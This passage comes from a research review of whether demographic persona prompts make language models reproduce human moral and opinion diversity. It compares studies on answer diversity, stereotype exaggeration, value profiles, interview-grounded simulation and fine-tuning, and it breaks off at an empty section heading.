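Here p₁ is the share of personas that chose 1, p₂ is the share that chose 2, and so on. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 5 if all ratings are equally common. A group that splits evenly between two ratings scores 2.

| | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.20 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B (role-play) | 1.95 |
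| Qwen3 30B | 2.01 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 2.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.99 |
| HER 32B (role-play) | 3.21 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B (role-play) | 4.27 |

A score of 1.20 would result if 91% of personas chose one rating and 9% chose another. On 17 of the 131 posts, all of Qwen3 4B's personas gave the same answer. Qwen3 32B's score of 1.83 is close to that of an even split between two ratings, but the formula doesn't account for which ratings the personas chose, so the score doesn't show that they took opposing sides. In the example that Xiao and colleagues illustrate, the most conservative and the most liberal personas both concentrated on the neutral rating of 3.

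The high scores aren't necessarily better. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model, so the disagreement was almost unrelated to the personas' politics. That could be realistic for quarrels between friends and relatives, but the study had no human ratings on the same five-point scale for comparison. Extra training for role-play raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.99 to 4.27 on moral questions but lowered it from 3.36 to 1.36 on a personality test, where people scored 3.69.

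Most of these models are small, and none is a general-purpose frontier model. Dillion and colleagues provide newer evidence about repeated moral answers from GPT-5, but they didn't test it with personas.

### What a higher temperature can't restore

Raising the temperature did not fix the lack of variety in GPT-4's answers. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1.2 and 1.4 for the four combinations of race and gender. The share of unusual words reached the human level only at 1.4, where the model produced nonsense, and the other three measures of diversity were still too low.

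Even when the text stays coherent, changing the temperature can't change the order in which a model ranks the answers. Suppose 60% of a group calls an act wrong, 5% is unsure and 35% calls it acceptable, while the model's probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, they become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The answers now vary more, but mostly because more of them are "unsure", which was already more common in the model's answers than in the group. No temperature can make "acceptable" more common than "unsure", as it is in the group.

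People's answers to different questions are also correlated. Suppose half of a group condemns both divorce and abortion and the other half accepts both. A model that answers each question separately, and condemns each act half the time, will match the group's totals on both questions. But about half of its simulated people will condemn one act and accept the other, which no one in the group does.

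| | Condemn both | Condemn only one | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Separate random answers | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The real group contains two camps, but half of the simulated people hold a combination of views that nobody in the real group holds. A higher temperature makes answers more random and can weaken any real pattern that different profiles have produced. If two answers correlate at 0.6 across simulated people, and we add independent random variation with the same variance to each answer, the correlation falls to 0.3. Random answers may partly explain why persona prompting recovered so few of the links between questions in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*.

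Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem in free text. They had each persona introduce itself three times and measured features of the writing. MiniMax-M2-Her wrote the most complex introductions by their measure, but only 17% of the variation was between personas, and the other 83% was between introductions by the same persona.

Other kinds of persona also produce varied answers. When Wang and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to cover as many different answers as possible to questions such as one about technology in therapy, prompts with personality types, star signs or random biographies did at least as well as prompts with race, gender or age. Varied answers therefore don't by themselves show that the model reproduces how the people described in the prompts disagree.

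Anthis and colleagues propose that a model first choose a simulated person's general characteristics with a lot of randomness, then answer specific questions with less. Two simulated Jordanian women could then differ in how devout they are, and each could answer the questions about divorce and abortion in keeping with her own beliefs. The model would still have to get the proportions right. If it wrongly made nine out of ten of these women devout, each woman's answers could be consistent, but together they would misrepresent the disagreement within the group.

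## Which groups the prompt fails, and why

A persona prompt could move the model's average answer toward a group's average even if it loses the disagreement within that group. Steerability measures whether the average moves this way. In some experiments, naming a group barely changes the model's answers, but in others it changes them far too much.

### Early measurements

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* tried to steer nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs toward 22 US groups, such as Republicans and Jewish people. It used 500 contentious questions from Pew surveys. Each prompt named the group in the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short autobiographical statement, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member.

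Most models moved somewhat closer to the groups' real answers. But the scores usually rose by a similar factor for every group, so the groups a model had represented badly still scored lower than the others.

Even these modest gains, measured on models that are all now obsolete, are probably overstated. For each question, the researchers tried all three prompts and kept the one whose result was closest to the group's real answers, but the unprompted model had only one score. If the prompts only scattered scores at random around the unprompted score, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of the three would still beat it by about 0.025 on average.

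Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models how offensive a member of a particular group, such as "a White person", would find a Reddit comment, or how polite they would find an email. The control prompt asked about "a person". A later version of the study added small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). The table shows the number of models in which naming a group significantly changed the error in predicting that group's average rating.

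| Label | Offensiveness: smaller error | Offensiveness: larger error | Politeness: smaller error | Politeness: larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Man | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Woman | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

When models rated how offensive comments were on a five-point scale, the label "White" made almost every model's ratings more accurate. The label "Black" lowered GPT-3.5's error by 0.18 points but raised Mistral's by 0.31. GPT-3.5's improvement is doubtful because, with that label, it gave no valid rating for 71% of the comments, compared with 1% when the prompt named no group.

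Without a label, the models' ratings were generally closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Some of this difference is noise, because fewer Black and Asian people rated each text.

### Profiles that worsen the fit

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* uses the same offensiveness and politeness ratings, plus ratings of how intimate tweets are. It covers 7,210 texts and 971 raters. The 23 models come from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families and have 4 to 70 billion parameters.

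The researchers tested whether noise in the ratings explained why the unprompted models fitted White and college-educated raters best. They repeated the comparison using only one randomly chosen rating per group and text. Much of the difference between groups disappeared in the base models, but every instruction-tuned model still fitted White raters better than Black raters.

Adding a profile improved the average fit in 10 of the 11 base models, and it helped every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the fit in five, worsened it in five and made no difference in two. The average change across the tuned models was near zero, but profiles moved them closer to White people, men and people with a high school or college education, and further from Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees.

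The paper describes this as a shift toward majority groups and away from minority groups, which fits race better than it fits gender or education. The effects were largest on offensiveness. Converted to earth mover's distance on the five-point scale, they were:

- 0.30 points further from Black raters
- 0.14 points further from women and from Asian raters
- 0.35 points further from Black women

Pooled over all three tasks, the loss for Black raters was 0.13 points, and the gain for White men was only 0.04.

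The gains also depended on the prompt's wording. When an interview prompt had the model state its own demographics, profiles worsened the tuned models' fit with all 16 groups, including White people and men. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that the interview format slightly improved most models' survey answers, but that benefit doesn't extend to these ratings.

### The right gap with the wrong average

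A persona can reproduce the difference between groups and still move the model's ratings further from those of the group it describes. Suppose Black raters give a set of comments an average offensiveness of 2.1 and everyone else gives them 1.9. If the unprompted model averages 2.3 and the Black persona averages 2.5, the persona has added the correct 0.2 points, but it is 0.4 points from the Black raters' average, while the unprompted model was 0.2 away.

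We can separate the two effects by comparing how far different profiles moved the average rating. The researchers report these shifts on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives the differences between them in points on the five-point scale. These differences are approximate because the groups rated partly different sets of texts.

| Gap in average rating | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
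|---|---|---|---|
| **Offensiveness** | | | |
| Black minus White | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Asian minus White | +0.06 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Women minus men | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| **Politeness** | | | |
| Black minus White | +0.12 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Asian minus White | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Women minus men | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| **Intimacy** | | | |
| Black minus White | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.19 |
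| Asian minus White | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Women minus men | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.06 |

On offensiveness, the base models nearly reproduced the gap between Black and White raters, while the tuned models exaggerated it by a factor of about 1.5. The tuned models also rated comments as more offensive when prompted as women than as men, although real women and men barely differed. On politeness, both kinds of model reversed the gap between Black and White raters.

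A profile improved the fit mostly when it happened to correct the model's general error. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's rating, the worse the fit became (correlation −0.93). On politeness, models without a profile averaged about 2.5 while people averaged 3.3, so almost any profile that raised the rating improved the fit, whatever group it named.

The tuned models may have learned to predict that women and Black people take offense easily, perhaps by imitating how outsiders portray them. Comparing each tuned model with its base version supports the idea that tuning strengthens this tendency, but doesn't identify which part of the training is responsible.

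How much this matters for moral judgment is less certain. Sun and colleagues describe offensiveness as a violation of expected social norms, which is close to moral wrongdoing but not the same. Someone can find a crude joke offensive without thinking it was wrong to tell it, and a polite fraudster can do wrong without offending anyone. Politeness depends more on status and social distance, and the intimacy of a tweet has little to do with morality. The offensiveness results are a reason to check race and gender personas on moral questions, but we can't infer from them how large the errors would be.

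### Religion and politics in SimBench

The SimBench benchmark covers more attributes. Hu and colleagues told models they were "a group of individuals with these shared characteristics" and asked what percentage of the group would choose each answer. They scored the predictions, with 100 for a perfect match, and compared the score for a named group with the score for the general population on the same question.

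| Attribute named in the prompt | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are, or how often they practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 |
| Employment | −3.0 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Marital status | −1.8 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

These figures combine five configurations of models released by early 2025. The loss ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning before it answered. The extra reasoning increased Claude's loss.

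Hu and colleagues chose survey questions on which demographic groups differ most, so they regard the losses as an upper bound. A random set of questions would probably produce smaller losses. The questions come from general surveys of attitudes in Africa, Europe, Latin America, the United States and elsewhere, and only some concern morality.

A model's score can drop when the prompt names a group even if the label improved its prediction for that group. Suppose 50% of the population and 80% of very religious people agree with a statement. A model that predicts 55% for the population is off by 5 points. If it predicts 70% for very religious people, it is off by 10, so its score falls. But without the label it would have predicted 55% for them too, an error of 25. To find out whether the label helped, we would have to score the population estimate against the religious group's answers, as *LLM-as-a-Demographic*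 does with its unprompted models.

The order of the attributes by error is also hard to interpret. A model that ignored every label would have small errors on gender if men and women answer alike, and large errors on religiosity if devout and secular people answer very differently. A model that exaggerated every difference could produce the same order. Errors are largest for religion and politics, but the results don't show whether models understate or exaggerate the differences between religious and political groups.

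### Identity that a model encodes but hardly uses

Robbani compared real survey answers from 169 US groups with the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a base model. He described each group by a pair of attributes, such as race and religion or age and party. When the prompt contained only the identity, the distances between groups in one attention head (a small component that passes information between words) correlated with the distances between their survey answers for all six pairs of attributes, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.67.

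Some of this resemblance comes from the wording of the descriptions. "College graduate" is close in meaning to "some college", and people who fit the two descriptions also tend to answer alike. After Robbani controlled for the similarity of the words, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The correlations stayed well above zero for every pair except race and religion, where the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

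To test whether the model used the identity, he replaced it entirely and compared the answers, which he read from the probabilities of the answer letters. Call the original group A and the new one B. His measure was:

improvement = distance of A's simulated answers from B's real answers − distance of B's simulated answers from B's real answers

The average improvement was about 0.004 scale points, when the model's average error was 0.37. That gives the figure of less than 2%.

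Two features of this measure make the effect look smaller than it is. It divides by the model's whole error, most of which is unrelated to the group. If two real groups were 0.1 points apart, a model that captured the difference perfectly would change its answer by only 27% of a 0.37-point error. The measure also counts only movement toward the right answer. If group B's true average is 3 and the simulated average moves from 2 to 4, the measured improvement is zero despite the two-point change.

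However, Robbani also gives an example that avoids both problems. On one question, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, but replacing the identity moved the model's answer by only 1.7 points, about 15% of the true difference. The model therefore still used the identity far too little.

A second set of questions shows how much the effect depends on the attributes. It also includes Mistral's instruction-tuned version.

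| Change in answers as a share of the model's error | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Race and political ideology | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and party | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Age and party | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Religion and party | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and religion | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Education and income | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Race and political ideology also gave the clearest result when Robbani copied the activity of one layer's attention heads from one group's prompt into another's. This moved the answers toward the copied group's real ones, 42% as far as replacing the whole identity did. For the other five pairs, the layer's effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Copying one layer might miss an identity stored across many layers, so these results don't prove that the identity had no influence.

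Part of the explanation may be that the model's internal representation of the identity weakens when the prompt also includes a question. With a question added, the correlation between internal and real distances fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party, but rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion.

The internal activity also didn't contain enough detail to identify which groups agree most with a particular statement. Robbani trained a simple predictor on this activity and tested it on groups it hadn't seen. For groups defined by age and party, its predictions were 0.211 from the real answers, compared with 0.300 for the model's own answers. But the average of the *other* groups' real answers to the same question was closer still, at 0.133. Most of the model's error was therefore in estimating how people in general answer the question,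 which no persona prompt is designed to fix.

### Differences that models invent

If real groups don't differ, any simulated gap between them is invented rather than exaggerated. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and models inkblots and abstract art with no established cultural meaning. Both named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind.

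Three hundred people answered for themselves, and others predicted what members of two opposing groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks, with prompts such as "You are a Republican" for the personal answers. A language model then classified the answers by group from the words alone, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Correct guesses by GPT-4o mini | Politics | Gender | City or country person |
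|---|---|---|---|
| People, own answers | 49% | 54% | 51% |
| People, predictions about groups | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, personas | 51% | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, predictions about groups | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2, personas | 64% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2, predictions about groups | 79% | 90% | 95% |

People's own answers hardly revealed which of these groups they belonged to. GPT-4o mini's answers as a Republican and as a Democrat were nearly indistinguishable, yet it predicted very different answers when asked about the two parties. People's predictions were also more distinct than their own answers, but less distinct than the models' predictions. Using Llama to guess the group from the answers gave broadly the same pattern.

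The instructions for predictions may have caused some of this contrast. They falsely said that research had found significant differences between the groups, and they asked about both groups, whereas a persona prompt named only one. The false statement could explain much of the difference between the models' personas and their predictions, but it can't easily explain why the models' predictions were more distinct than people's, because people read it too.

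Another drawback of using a language model to guess the group is that it can detect only the differences it already associates with that group. If men and women saw different things in an inkblot, but the differences weren't stereotypical, its accuracy might stay near 50%. Moral views also don't depend on what people see in an inkblot, so the experiment is relevant to moral personas only because it shows that a label can affect the same model's output very differently in different tasks.

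### Too little identity or too much?

Mistral's answers hardly changed with the persona's identity. In Suchecki and Florès's data, by contrast, profiles influenced GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash far too much. Chen and colleagues similarly found that political views predicted models' answers about gender roles far better than they predicted people's answers. These findings could all be correct if the studies differ in a relevant way.

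A model can understate the effect of identity by one measure and overstate it by another. Suppose two real groups differ by 0.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each, while their simulated versions differ by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The simulated gap is a third of the real one, but group membership explains 50% of the variation in the simulated answers and 8% in the real ones, because the simulated members of each group hardly differ from one another.

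This explains some of the high η² values, which small samples also inflate. It can't explain all of the overuse, because Suchecki and Florès measured the profiles' influence in units of human variance and still found it 2.4 to 3.2 times too large. The political gaps on loyalty, authority and purity that we calculated from Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' results were also too large in scale points.

**The attribute.** Mistral responded most to political ideology, and several cases of caricature involve politics, including the progressive persona that preferred to save lower-status people. Political labels may influence models more than other labels do. Language models also tend to exaggerate party positions when asked to estimate them.

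But this explanation has exceptions in both directions. Mistral responded weakly to party, which is as political as ideology. Mistral responded least to education and income, yet education produced one of the most extreme gaps in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. In Xiao and colleagues' test on everyday quarrels, ideology explained almost none of the variation in any model's answers.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model to predict a group's answers produces larger differences than asking it to answer as a member. Similarly, GPT-5.4's answers moved closer to a country's when it predicted them than when it adopted a persona. Chen and colleagues asked for predictions about a specific person, which may have contributed to the exaggeration they found.

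That explanation isn't sufficient either. The ordinary persona prompt "You are a conservative person" and its progressive counterpart still produced a caricature in GPT-4o. Robbani's prompts described a survey respondent in the third person and had little effect. He also gave only two attributes at a time, while Suchecki and Florès's profiles included personal values, which should influence answers more.

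Robbani read the probabilities of answer letters, which can be a poor guide to what a model would write, and he limits his conclusion to that method. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* also used letter probabilities, but its tuned models exaggerated the gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness, and its base models got the gap nearly right. So neither reading letter probabilities nor using a base model is enough to remove the effect of identity on the answers.

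The type of question may matter more. A model can produce a gap in offensiveness ratings by applying one general expectation, such as that Black people are more easily offended, to every comment. This doesn't work for survey questions, because the group that agrees more with one statement may agree less with the next. Mistral's ranking of groups on individual questions correlated only 0.06 to 0.11 with the real ranking, although sampling noise would have allowed more than 0.8.

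Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of identity, even in Mistral. Replacing the identity changed the tuned version's answers roughly twice as much as the base version's, by 0.026 scale points against 0.012. As a share of each version's error, the changes were closer, at 3.9% and 3.2%, because the tuned version's error was much larger (0.66 against 0.37).

Tuning could do this by concentrating probability on the model's likeliest answer. Suppose a base model gives "agree" a probability of 52% for liberals and 48% for conservatives. If tuning has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.05, these become 83% and 17%, and the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 66. On a question where the base model gives 70% and 66%, both rise above 99.9%, and the gap nearly disappears. The same tuning could therefore produce caricature on some questions and convergence on others.

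Two findings indirectly support this idea. The base models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* spread their answers over nearly the whole scale, while the tuned ones concentrated theirs on one or two options. In 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues found that tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but made them worse where people are most divided. If sharpening is the cause, exaggerated gaps should be most common on questions where the base model's answers are almost evenly split, but none of these studies tested that.

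Sharpening doesn't explain why the tuned models differ. Even after the effect of identity doubled in the tuned Mistral, it moved the model's answers by less than three hundredths of a point. Size doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because one of Chen and colleagues' four models had only 8 billion parameters, and all four had a larger median gap than humans did, though small samples probably account for part of that. The cause could be Mistral's age, its particular training or the Pew questions.

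Separating them would require running an old and a new model on the same moral questions, with race and ideology in separate personas and with both "answer as" and "predict" prompts. Robbani replaced identities only in the two Mistral models, and the studies that found the strongest overuse didn't run that replacement test on their own models.

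## Giving the model more than a demographic label

Demographic identity predicts moral judgments only weakly, so even a model that used it perfectly would miss most of the disagreement between people. In Suchecki and Florès's survey data, profiles that included personal values still left about 81% of the variation in answers unexplained. Researchers have therefore tried giving models other information, such as the values people appeal to, their earlier answers, or long interviews, and training models on what members of a group have written. This information has to come from real people, since personas can become more alike when more invented detail is added.

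### Value profiles from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested demographic personas and value profiles on everyday quarrels from the AITA forum. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o mini retell them without the forum's jargon, to make models less likely to recognize a post or side with its narrator. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o mini never identified as AITA posts in three attempts. That left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment consists of a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a reason.

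Ten models, run at temperature 1, judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The error is the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behavior acceptable. For example, if 60% of people and 90% of model answers called it acceptable, the error is 0.30.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o1, no persona | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, no persona | 0.29 |
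| Five other models, no persona | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Personas with an age and gender | 0.29 |
| Personas with inferred age, gender and politics | 0.27 |
| All ten models pooled | 0.22 |
| Value profiles | 0.08 |

The paper's text reports an average error of 0.25 for the best unprompted models, all from OpenAI, and describes the personas as slightly worse. An error of 0.25 is poor, because the dilemmas are spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, and tossing a coin for every verdict would also give about 0.25. The models did well where people agreed, but the GPT models' error rose to about 0.34 on the most divided dilemmas, where they often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

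The personas may not have done any harm. The paper gives one score for each kind of persona, not broken down by model, and the ten models without personas also averaged 0.29. If the persona scores are averages over the same ten models, adding an age and gender left the average unchanged, and the inferred profiles helped slightly.

The demographics are uncertain. The age-and-gender personas rely on the limited number of commenters who had stated their age and gender. The researchers inferred other profiles from the forums each commenter used, averaging existing scores for how old, female or conservative each forum's users tend to be. This method could mislabel someone who often comments on a conservative forum to argue. The researchers also didn't compare older personas with older commenters, or female personas with female commenters, so the experiment can't show whether personas reproduced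 any difference between groups.

The models' reasons drew on a narrower range of values than people's. The researchers used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in each reason and sorted them into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all mentions in the models' reasons, but only 35.2% in people's. Nine of the ten values were the same, so the models mostly relied on the right values but overused them. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

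To restore the variety, the researchers drew value profiles from the human reasons, a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling:

1. They count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons.
2. They adjust these frequencies for the dilemma's topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to model sets of proportions. A setting called α controls how far a topic can depart from the overall frequencies.
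3. For each judgment they want to simulate, they draw a profile at random, for example three values with weights that sum to 1.
4. They tell the model to judge the dilemma by that profile alone.

One simulated commenter might give autonomy a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and responsibility 0.2, while another cares mainly about honesty. The profiles don't contain a verdict, so the model still has to infer one from the values.

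Value profiles reduced the average error from 0.22, the score of the ten pooled models, to 0.08. The 64.3% improvement in the paper's abstract is this relative reduction in error, not the share of judgments that were correct.

On the most divided dilemmas, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.05. Random verdicts would do about as well on these dilemmas, because the human share always lies between 40% and 60%. But they would do badly where people agree, so the low overall error means the profiles did more than add noise. Profiles built the same way from moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, which suggests that variety alone isn't enough.

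The error of 0.08 is probably too optimistic. The value frequencies came from the reasons people gave for these same judgments, and the researchers tried five settings of α, which gave errors from 0.08 to 0.18, and used the best one. Chance alone would produce a difference of roughly 0.08 between two samples of 32 verdicts from the same population, so the result leaves almost no room for mistakes by the model. A fairer test used 300 dilemmas that were not used to build the list of values, and the error fell from 0.24 to 0.11, a reduction of 54%. That is still a large gain, but these dilemmas came from the same forum, so we don't know how well the profiles would represent anyone else.

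The profiles also contain no demographics. They restore disagreement among Reddit commenters in general, but can't be used to compare older and younger commenters. A researcher would need a separate set of profiles for each group to do that, and would have to know which group the writer of each reason belonged to.

### Adding political and moral attitudes

Surveys avoid that problem because they record people's attitudes and demographics together. *Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) used the 2020 American National Election Studies to build profiles from up to 25 facts about each respondent. Nine were demographic, seven were political attitudes (such as ideology, party and trust in the media), and nine were moral or social views (such as support for the death penalty). Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B used these profiles to predict each respondent's answers to ten questions on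 subjects including gay marriage, gun laws and refugees.

Demographics alone never gave Gemma its best result on any question, by any of the three measures. Its best profiles nearly always included political attitudes, moral views or both. More facts helped on refugees, where the distance between Gemma's answers and the real distribution fell from 0.37 with three facts to 0.11 with all seven political attitudes. But on gay marriage, the distance rose from 0.10 with three facts to 0.19 with the best of the fuller profiles.

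Miranda and Balbi compared the language models with random forests, a statistical method that combines many decision trees. The forests were trained on two thirds of the respondents and predicted the answers of the rest, whereas the language models had no training on the survey. When each method used its best profile, the forests predicted individuals' answers better than Gemma on six of the ten questions, worse on two, and equally well on two. The largest difference was on gun laws, where the forest scored 0.70 and Gemma 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both had only demographics, Gemma scored 0.33 lower than the forest on that question.

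Gemma came closer than the forest to the overall distribution of answers on six of the ten questions. Miranda and Balbi suggest that a language model learns from web text how opinions are distributed in a population. A simpler explanation is that the forest predicts each person's most likely answer, which leaves out minority views. If 70% of the people with every profile supported a policy, the forest would predict 100% support. Drawing answers from its estimated probabilities instead might remove much of Gemma's advantage.

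### Earlier answers and interviews

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people by giving a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions, most about personality, reasoning and economic choices. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as fairness, privacy and politics.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
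|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers, with demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. But the correlations were still weak. Squaring them shows that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question, and demographics for about 2%. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

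Interviews produced much better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also filled in surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the updated version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

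| Source of the predicted answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, short self-description | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

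A demographic persona on a current frontier model was therefore barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The weakness of demographic prompts isn't confined to the older models used in most moral experiments. Paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves didn't help either.

An earlier version of this study became well known for simulations that matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. On the newer figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on that scale, which makes the 85% less impressive. The improvement from 60.4% to 72.8% is better evidence because it closes about two thirds of the gap between the demographic persona's accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

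Interviews and survey answers also reduced both flattening and exaggerated political differences. They recovered 57% of the spread in people's answers that demographic personas missed. They also removed 60% of the personas' excess ideological sorting, Park and colleagues' term for how closely people's attitudes follow their political ideology. If the average correlation with ideology were 0.2 in people and 0.5 with demographic personas, removing 60% of the excess would lower it to 0.32. The simulated people would still be more predictable from their politics than real people are.

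Why did two hours of interview help so much when 500 answers helped so little? The two studies used different models and measures, which may be part of the reason. I think the subject matter is a more likely one, though.<br>

The interviews and surveys covered politics, religion and family, which are also topics in the General Social Survey, while the twins' personality tests and pricing questions had little to do with many of the new studies. Park and colleagues' other results fit this explanation, since the same interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of how participants would divide real money in economic games.

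In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), too, the prompt and the test questions covered the same subject. People's earlier answers about privacy helped a model predict their answers to unseen questions from the same surveys, whether the prompt contained the raw answers or a written summary. The baseline was a model with no information about the person, so the result doesn't show that earlier answers work better than demographics.

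### Training on a group's writing or answers

Unlike a prompt, training can change what a model associates with a group. For each of several groups, OpinionGPT adds a separate set of weights to a model, trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of that group, such as Germans, answer questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compared OpinionGPT with persona prompts on the same underlying model, Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini. Both versions answered 193 World Values Survey questions as each of ten groups, including men, women, liberals, conservatives and Germans. Because OpinionGPT was trained on forum posts rather than survey answers, this tested the method on a new kind of question.

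OpinionGPT's answers were closer to the real answers than the unprompted model's for all ten groups, and closer than the persona prompts' for eight of them. However, this general advantage did not extend to the survey's section on ethical values, so the result may not carry over to moral judgment. Persona prompts also produced too little disagreement within groups, less than the unprompted model did, while OpinionGPT often produced more than exists among real people.

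Neither method kept the correlations between answers. In the table, 1 would mean that the pattern of correlations matched the human one perfectly.

| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT was better on single questions and worse on the links between them. One possible reason is that each group has its own added weights, so training can push two groups apart in ways unrelated to their real differences, whereas persona prompts use the same weights for every group. Phi-3 Mini is also a small, old model, and a larger one might keep more of the pattern.

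Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' survey answers and tested it on the others. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. Training couldn't make up for missing information about the person, since the trained model reached 62.2% when the prompt contained only demographics.

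That test used new people, but the model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. OpinionGPT was tested on new questions, but only for groups in its training data. Neither experiment shows how a model performs on a group absent from its training data, which is the case that matters most for small minorities.

### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues think these problems are solvable. They name five: too little diversity, bias in how models represent groups, sycophancy, "alienness" (humanlike answers produced in non-humanlike ways) and poor generalization to new situations. They argue that most studies so far have used only a few of the available methods, so disappointing results may reflect simple prompts more than the limits of the models. Park and colleagues' results support this, because the same model did much better when given better information.

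They also cite a study of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of the treatments. Its predictions had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for predictions by ordinary people. But they were substantially worse for particular groups than for the whole population, which matters because demographic personas are meant to capture differences between groups.

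Anthis and colleagues discourage explicit demographic prompts. A phrase such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" may lead the model to draw on articles about ethnicity instead of text such a man would write. Instruction tuning could make this worse by rewarding the model for guessing what the typical member of the group wants to hear. They recommend giving the model interviews, or messages and social media posts that people have agreed to share. Their optimism about simulation is therefore compatible with most of the evidence against demographic personas.

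Critics doubt that better prompts are enough. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Agnew and coauthors, which concluded that proposals to replace participants conflict with the basic values of research on people. Greater accuracy wouldn't fully answer that objection, since people who take part in a study can refuse a question, object to its wording or give an answer nobody expected. Peng and colleagues also worry that companies are already selling digital twins whose accuracy on new questions is poor.

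Anthis and colleagues propose testing simulations on data collected after the model was trained, and publishing the predictions before the human results come in. This would be especially useful for moral questions, because many questionnaires and dilemmas have been online for years and models may have seen the published results.

### What is left to simulate

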